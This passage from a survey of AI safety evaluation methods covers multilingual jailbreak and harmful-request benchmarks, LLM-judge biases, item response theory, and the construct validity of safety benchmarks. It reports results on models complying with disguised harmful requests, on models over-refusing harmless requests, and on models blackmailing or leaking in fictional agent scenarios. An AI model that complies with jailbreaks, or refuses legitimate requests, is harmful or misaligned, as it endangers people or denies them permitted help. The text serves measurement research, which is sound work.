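| Model | English original | Translated | Localised | Harmless requests refused |
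|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Olmo tied for safest in English and was the least safe after translation. Llama was the least safe in English but did much better in other languages. The Spearman correlation between the English and translated rankings, calculated from these rates, is only 0.33, or 0.80 without Olmo. The correlation between the translated and localised rankings is 0.92. On a second set of 500 requests, many of them disguised, the same two correlations are 0.79 and 0.95. Moving from English to other languages therefore changed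 the order of the models more than adding local content did.

The English column uses the original prompts, while the other versions include new harmful terms and paraphrases. On the second set, paraphrased templates raised failure rates by up to 3.7 points, so some of the increase there may come from the rewording rather than the language. Paraphrasing had no such effect on the HarmBench prompts, which makes it a poor explanation for Olmo's rise from 0% to 13.7%.

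Neuwinger and colleagues compared matched prompts and found that localisation lowered the failure rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and for six of seven on the second set. With the rest of the wording held fixed, local and generic terms caused failures about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term failed with both.

As the researchers conclude, localised prompts reveal failures that translated prompts miss. But a second batch of generic terms might have done so too, because testing only one set of terms per template missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. To attribute the additional failures to local content, a tester would need to know how much the failures revealed by two batches of generic terms overlap.

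The refusal column shows that similarly safe models can differ in how useful they are. GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 were almost equally hard to misuse, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless requests. The true rates of refusing harmless requests are probably lower than those in the table, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

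### Separating the language from the country

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and setting independently. Each of its 670 prompts with national references has four versions, in English or Korean and set in the United States or South Korea. Another 565 prompts have no national references and differ only in language. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts. Each reply is scored from 0 to 100 against a checklist of harmful details, and the score is the weighted share of those details that the reply contains.

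Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points larger in the American setting than in the Korean one, so a tester who only translated American prompts would overestimate how much switching to Korean makes these models safer on prompts set in Korea.

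These results seem to contradict earlier findings that translation makes models easier to misuse. The style of the prompts explains much of the conflict. People had refined the original prompts, which used tricks such as role-play, against mostly American models. Lee and colleagues removed these tricks and tested the same requests in one or two plain sentences. The table gives the average change from English to Korean, in harm-score points for the disguised prompts and in percentage points of compliance for the plain ones:

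| Models | Disguised requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | -4.0 | -4.5 |
| Open | -13.7 | +6.0 |

Open models looked much safer in Korean than in English on the disguised requests (jailbreaks), but less safe on the plain ones. Translation may have broken tricks that depended on their English wording. This would be a form of the selection effect that occurs when testers refine items against particular models. An attacker who refined prompts in Korean would avoid this problem, so the translated jailbreaks may understate the risk.

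Closed models became more cautious in both cases. Some of this caution was indiscriminate, since refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, roughly doubling in some cases. But even among replies that engaged with the disguised requests rather than refusing them, Lee and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 models gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean.

The difference may not go in the same direction on other tests, even in Korean. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, a benchmark with model-generated prompts on a broader range of harms, in which prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations.

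### Smaller gaps outside English

*AIR-BENCH Live* found only a small average safety gap between English and its machine-translated prompts in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. For the twelve models that scored below the ceiling, the average safety score was 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. Because the four-language score includes English, the drop for the other three languages is about 0.04.

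Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed much more than that average, falling from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other languages. It ranked fourth of the 12 models in English and roughly tenth in the other languages, while Llama 3.3 70B kept the same score and moved from fifth to third. The rank correlation between the models' English results and their results in the other languages is about 0.76.

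Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a clearer contrast in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts from HarmBench, but it gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. There were unsafe answers in all five languages, and 24 of the 35 were to prompts that included background material, which made up a third of the set.

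The reported p-value of 0.0013 was calculated as if the 375 answers were independent, although they came from five translations of the same 75 prompts. A small classifier labelled every answer, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The experiment is decent evidence that English testing missed something in this model, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much.

### When a confused model looks safe

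A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may produce nonsense, and a judge that looks only for harmful content will count the nonsense as safe. Gaikwad found this problem in HarmBench's copyright prompts. The model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so it appeared less prone to copyright violations in Yoruba. Gaikwad left those prompts out of the results because they measured language ability rather than safety.

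Choi and colleagues addressed the same problem by counting irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Of seven local models that failed on fewer than 35% of jailbreak prompts, four gave more of these replies than proper refusals. CroissantLLM, a French model, failed on only 8.0% of prompts but scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. This breakdown is better evidence of confusion than the correlation of -0.81 across local models. That correlation is partly automatic, because a reply can't be counted as both harmful and incoherent.

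Confusion doesn't explain every case in which a model looks safer outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models (each a model with particular sampling settings) on MultiJail. Of these, 22 failed most often in English. The Grok models failed on 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The researchers found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's replies, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

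Of the 22 configurations, 16 are Grok and four are DeepSeek, so they aren't 22 independent models. The result shows that failure rates don't always rise outside English, but not that a third of all models are safer in other languages.

### What item response theory separates

The model of ability minus difficulty that defines differential item functioning comes from item response theory. Zhang, Patel and colleagues extended it to several languages:

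P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language, relative to English
- β, the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt for every model
- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language
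- α, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones

In the formula, δ is the interaction between model and language, and τ is a form of differential item functioning. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The chance of a safe reply in English is then σ(1.5), or 82%. In Swahili, if γ is 0.3 and δ is -0.2, the chance falls to σ(1.0), or 73%. If one prompt also has a τ of 1, its chance falls to 50%. A raw failure rate would combine these causes, while the formula separates them, attributing the first drop to the language and the model and the second to the prompt.

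The data alone can't determine all these terms, because making every Swahili prompt harder has the same effect as making Swahili harder. The researchers therefore assumed that the 40 prompts whose results varied least between languages had a τ close to zero, and that most other prompts had a small one. The choice of English as the reference also affects which prompts have the highest τ. When the researchers used other languages instead, the lists of the top 100 prompts overlapped by only 38% on average, though this was far more than chance would predict.

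Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered more for extreme cases. Among the 50 most extreme prompts, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, including one that changed starting a car without its key to warming it up. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American slur that meant little in the other language. If translation makes all prompts in a language somewhat harder, however, γ will absorb that effect and the 1% figure will leave it out.

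The formula also counts a confused reply that the judge marked as safe the same way as a refusal. Both would raise δ and make the model appear safer in that language, so testers still need a separate comprehension check like the one on Grok.

### Judges that misread other languages

An LLM judge can treat translated text differently from native text even when the meaning is the same. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages. Each pair contained a human-written text and a version of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only the choices that stayed the same. GPT-4o's preference for the machine-translated version was minimal in languages with plenty of training text but much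 stronger in those with little.

The judge tended to prefer text whose internal representation was closer to English and text that was easier to predict from an English translation. The second pattern resembles the preference for familiar text that may partly explain why judges favor their own output. These texts came from a reading-comprehension test, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would mislabel a harmful answer. But it gives testers a reason to check judges on text originally written in each language as well as on translations.

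Lee and colleagues found that a panel of judges that is good for one version of a prompt may be mediocre for another. They tried all 2,024 combinations of three judges from a pool of 24. The best combination for the original English scored 0.88 on F1, a measure of accuracy at finding harmful content, but 0.75 on the localised Korean version. Some of the drop is probably due to luck, because the best of 2,024 combinations on a small sample tends to look better than it is. For the main test, they chose a panel that scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on all four versions.

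In the joint testing exercise that produced the copyright example, government bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Native speakers and a model both judged whether each reply was acceptable, which required it to be relevant as well as safe. On the human verdicts, Mistral Large gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and Gemma 2 did so 73.7% of the time. Each model stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of its English result in every language.

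The judge made enough errors to hide or create gaps of that size. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Its most common error was to accept a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, especially in languages where they are more common.

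Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and laws in prompts, testing judges in each language, running tests more than once and giving incoherent or mixed-language replies their own labels. They caution that their own results come from a single run and most languages had few reviewers. Some reviewers changed their verdicts when they saw the same borderline reply again, so native speakers need clear rules too.

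## When do items from different sources measure the same construct?

Items from two sources measure the same construct when models' scores for a trait on one source predict their scores for that trait on the other better than scores for a different trait do. Few safety benchmarks have clearly passed this test. Two sets of items can agree simply because they share a scoring method or because better models do well on both, and they can disagree because each covers a different part of a broad trait.

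### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its scores relate to other measurements as the theory of the trait predicts. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske developed part of this idea into the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the sets of scores with each other. Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The same prompts could therefore be valid for finding faults in a model but not for ranking models.

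Jacobs and Wallach brought this approach to algorithmic fairness in 2021, arguing that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and how people measure it. In 2025 Wallach and colleagues separated four levels: a broad background concept, a precise version of it, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurement. For honesty, these might be everything people mean by the word, a tendency not to assert what the model takes to be false, a set of prompts with a judge, and a score of 72%. Two sources of items can differ in their precise version of the concept before anyone writes a prompt. Salaudeen and colleagues added in the same year that broader claims need stronger evidence.

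Suppose a tester measures honesty and refusal of harmful requests, each with human-written and with model-generated items, and correlates the scores across models. Here are three invented outcomes:

| Correlation between | Traits dominate | Source dominates | General factor dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on human-written items and honesty on generated items | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Honesty and refusal, both on human-written items | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
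| Honesty on human-written items and refusal on generated items | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

A high correlation in the top row is convergent evidence that the two sources measure the same trait. Low correlations in the other rows are discriminant evidence that honesty and refusal are different traits and that the tests can distinguish them. The first column shows both kinds of evidence. In the second, a model's honesty score depends more on the source of the items than on honesty. The third column has the highest convergent correlation, but a model's honesty score on one source predicts its refusal score on the other almost as well as its honesty score, so both sources may only be separating good models from bad ones.

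### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this design in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* to five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold. They combined every prompt set with every scorer and tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three versions altered to stop them refusing, and six popular fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded the same answers, so changing the scorer could not change the behaviour being graded.

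The scorers often reached very different verdicts on those answers. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts only answers that give specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons that needed to distinguish between models because it gave nearly every model the same score.

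Unsafe rates varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same (0.099). The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), which the researchers call suggestive. Other benchmarks might give the opposite result, because these five prompt sets draw on similar policies. That limits how much the prompts can differ, and nothing comparable limited the scorers.

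Models in the middle of the ranking moved most. One finance model ranged across nine positions and a medical model across six. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the three models altered to stop refusing stayed among the four least safe. Buyers also most need help choosing between the middle-ranked models, which have similar scores.

### How prompt selection affected the scorers

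The scorers agreed more on some prompts than on others. For each prompt set, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much unsafe rates varied from scorer to scorer:

| Prompt set | How its makers chose or built the prompts | Average standard deviation across scorers |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Kept prompts with specific, checkable answers | 0.107 |
| JailbreakBench | Kept behaviours that a model can carry out in one text reply | 0.108 |
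| HEx-PHI | Mixed human and automated construction | 0.142 |
| HarmEval | Kept prompts that an older classifier rated highly toxic | 0.197 |

Scorers rarely disagree about the reply to a request for a specific dangerous fact, because the reply either contains the fact or doesn't. But a question in toxic language may have no dangerous answer, and models often respond to these with a mixture of refusal and explanation, which one scorer counts as safe and another as harmful.

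The four sets differ in author, topic and filter, so HEx-PHI's middle position doesn't show that automated writing causes disagreement. They also differ in how often models answer them, and if models refuse nearly everything in a set, even very different scorers will agree. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need to have people and a model write prompts on the same topics from the same brief, then put both batches through the same filter and scorers.

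### Which harms do benchmarks agree about?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then treated kinds of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. The convergent correlation measures how well different benchmarks agree when they rank models on the same harm. The discriminant correlation measures how well a benchmark's ranking for that harm agrees with its rankings for other harms.

| Harm | Convergent | Discriminant |
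|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The convergent correlation is higher for four of the ten harms, but that count means little. The gap is at most 0.03 in each of the first seven rows, while a single correlation near 0.8 from 13 models has a standard error of about 0.1. Those seven rows are better read as near-ties and the other three as clear failures.

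The near-ties resemble the third column of the invented example. Different benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, but a model's rank on fraud also predicts its rank on malware or adult content. This is probably due in part to the choice of models, because a model altered to stop refusing will do badly on almost every kind of harm, and that alone raises all the correlations.

In the three failures, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm. Some privacy prompts ask how criminals could use surveillance cameras or leaked data to learn about people. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation of this, while others penalise only instructions that somebody could follow. The benchmarks were also matched only by category name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may ask about different things. A tester who replaced one benchmark's privacy items with another's could easily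 mistake a difference in scoring or subject matter for an effect of authorship.

### The scorer is part of the test

Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

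Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their harmful rate changed by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human verdicts to show which wording was most accurate, but the contrast suggests that a judge's wording matters most when the definition of harm doesn't settle a hard question, such as how closely a paraphrase may follow a protected text.

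The scoring formula can also change the construct, even if the items and answers stay the same. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed this for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always reports 90%. Both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09, because the Brier score also penalises wrong answers. Across chat models tested on the same exam questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error.

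In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing a scoring format or a subject does more to make benchmarks rank models alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that separated models and gave usable output. Two benchmarks tended to rank models more alike if they shared a format or a subject, but the effect of format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138 in a joint regression). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with an LLM judge and all the others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared.

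Benchmarks for social bias had the same problem. Rankings on gender items agreed more closely with rankings on race items from the same benchmark than with rankings on gender items from another benchmark, as in the second column of the invented example. Benchmarks can differ in wording, task and scoring as well as source, so this result doesn't show which of these is responsible.

### Why can agreement be misleading?

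Scores on two tests can correlate because both depend on general ability. If each test correlates 0.9 with ability and they share nothing else, they will correlate 0.81 with each other (0.9 × 0.9). A tester who saw only the 0.81 might wrongly conclude that both tests measure honesty.

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests correlate with general capability. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score and correlated it with safety scores across chat models. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral norms. A new version of TruthfulQA from any source could therefore rank models much as the original does just because stronger models know more facts. Resistance to sycophancy correlated negatively with capability, at -0.67.

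Newer results are just as mixed. *Pressure Reveals Character* found that a single factor explained 60.2% of the variation in its scores and correlated at 0.72 with a capability index. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, safety correlated at only about 0.10 with general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (-0.44).

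The general factor in *Pressure Reveals Character* may reflect a real shared trait, since training that makes a model more honest could also make it less manipulative. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored all the behaviours on the same five-point scale, so biases in its scoring could have raised many of the correlations. Developers may also train against many faults at once, which would make good behaviours occur together even if they have separate causes.

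In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

However, these factors also divide the benchmarks by type of scorer:

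| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | *TruthfulQA*, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor, plausibly because of how they are scored. Scoring all eight sets of answers with each type of scorer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did with their five, would show how much of this factor structure remains.

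Model size can produce a general factor too. Kearns (2026), in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in ability benchmarks is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns therefore uses a statistical model in which size helps predict abilities, and abilities predict scores with some error. This model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than one that derived abilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

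Testers can also check whether two tests still agree after adjusting for ability, which is the idea behind incremental proxy validity in the study of translated tests. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with ability and 0.85 with each other, the correlation that remains is (0.85 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²), or 0.58. Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability when comparing AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. The adjusted correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This is decent evidence that both tests measure a shared tendency to comply with harmful requests, but not that either measures safety in general. A general factor could also account for some of the close agreement between WildChat and Petri.

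### Why can disagreement be harmless?

When few models are tested, two measures can appear to disagree strongly by chance. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of -0.64 between AgentHarm and a measure from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. This suggested that models that did well on one did badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

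Two good tests may also cover different parts of a construct. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs such as heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues point out that the parts of such a score need not correlate. A weak correlation between heart rate and breathing wouldn't make either a bad measurement. Similarly, one privacy test might check whether a model helps a stalker find an address, and another whether it keeps a user's medical details out of an email.

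Many benchmark makers don't say precisely what they mean to measure, which makes disagreement hard to interpret. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined their construct, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. For 61.2% of the benchmarks, the construct was treated as a combination of several parts. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the results with another benchmark for a similar construct, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling of items. Without a definition and a sampling plan, nobody can tell whether items from a new source cover the same construct badly or measure a different construct.

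Disagreement between tests of the same construct is more worrying when one of them agrees better with tests of something else. One item in BBQ, a social bias benchmark, mentions a woman and a man who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with rankings from other bias benchmarks. Having a different author rewrite the items wouldn't solve this, because items in the same format would need the same reasoning.

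### Does construction matter more than source?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that what a benchmark measures depends on how it is built, not on where its data comes from. Two trained coders rated benchmarks on eight features of real interaction, such as whether the test scores a model for clarifying vague requests. Chatbot Arena received partial credit on four features, while Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, received partial credit on one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores single replies against checklists. It received partial credit on two features.

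These examples show that real conversations don't guarantee a realistic test, but not that the source has no effect. The coders read papers and documentation, and the researchers ran no models for this part of the study, so it provides no evidence about scores or rankings. It also compares different constructions of similar data. To show that source doesn't matter, researchers would have to put items from different sources through the same construction.

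The closest experiments of that kind have mixed results. The gap between human-written and model-written trait questions almost closed when better generators also followed the human topics, which supports Vishwarupe and colleagues. But machine translation lowered every model's average score in *MultiLoKo* even though the underlying questions were the same, and models gained an advantage when they wrote the answer key to fixed mathematics questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that changing the prompts changed unsafe rates under a fixed scorer, but they did not establish that authorship was the cause.

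Part of the dispute is over the term "data source", which in the audit refers only to the raw material, such as a log of conversations. Much of an item's provenance is how it was constructed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that testers learn little about what items measure from knowing only whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Deliberately different benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception. They admitted a benchmark for a fault only if it differed from the others for that fault in at least one of four respects: subject area, data-generation pipeline, scorer, or interaction setting (such as single-turn or agentic). They also read about 25 items and 25 replies from each candidate to check the labels and make sure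 the benchmark produced the intended behaviour.

The rule prevents near-copies from counting as independent evidence. But one difference satisfies it, so two benchmarks on different subjects could still share a generator and a judge. The rule also doesn't require the benchmarks to agree.

The training results provide another kind of convergent evidence, because if two tests measure the same construct, training that improves a model on one should improve it on the other. Chen and colleagues had the agents improve small models on three to five benchmarks per fault, then tested the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The leading method improved the unseen score for all ten faults, while training against a single benchmark did not transfer to the unseen one. Comparing each model with its own earlier version keeps differences in size or initial ability between models from confounding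 the result.

The strength of this evidence depends on how different the unseen benchmark was. For hallucination it was a separate dataset, but for power-seeking it was another set of games from the same benchmark. An improvement on both tests could also come from a broader change in the model. A model that learns to refuse more of everything will do better on many tests of harmful requests, whoever wrote them, so a tester also needs harmless requests to tell whether the model has become safer or only stricter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which counts refusals of harmless requests as failures, with a correlation of about -0.7.
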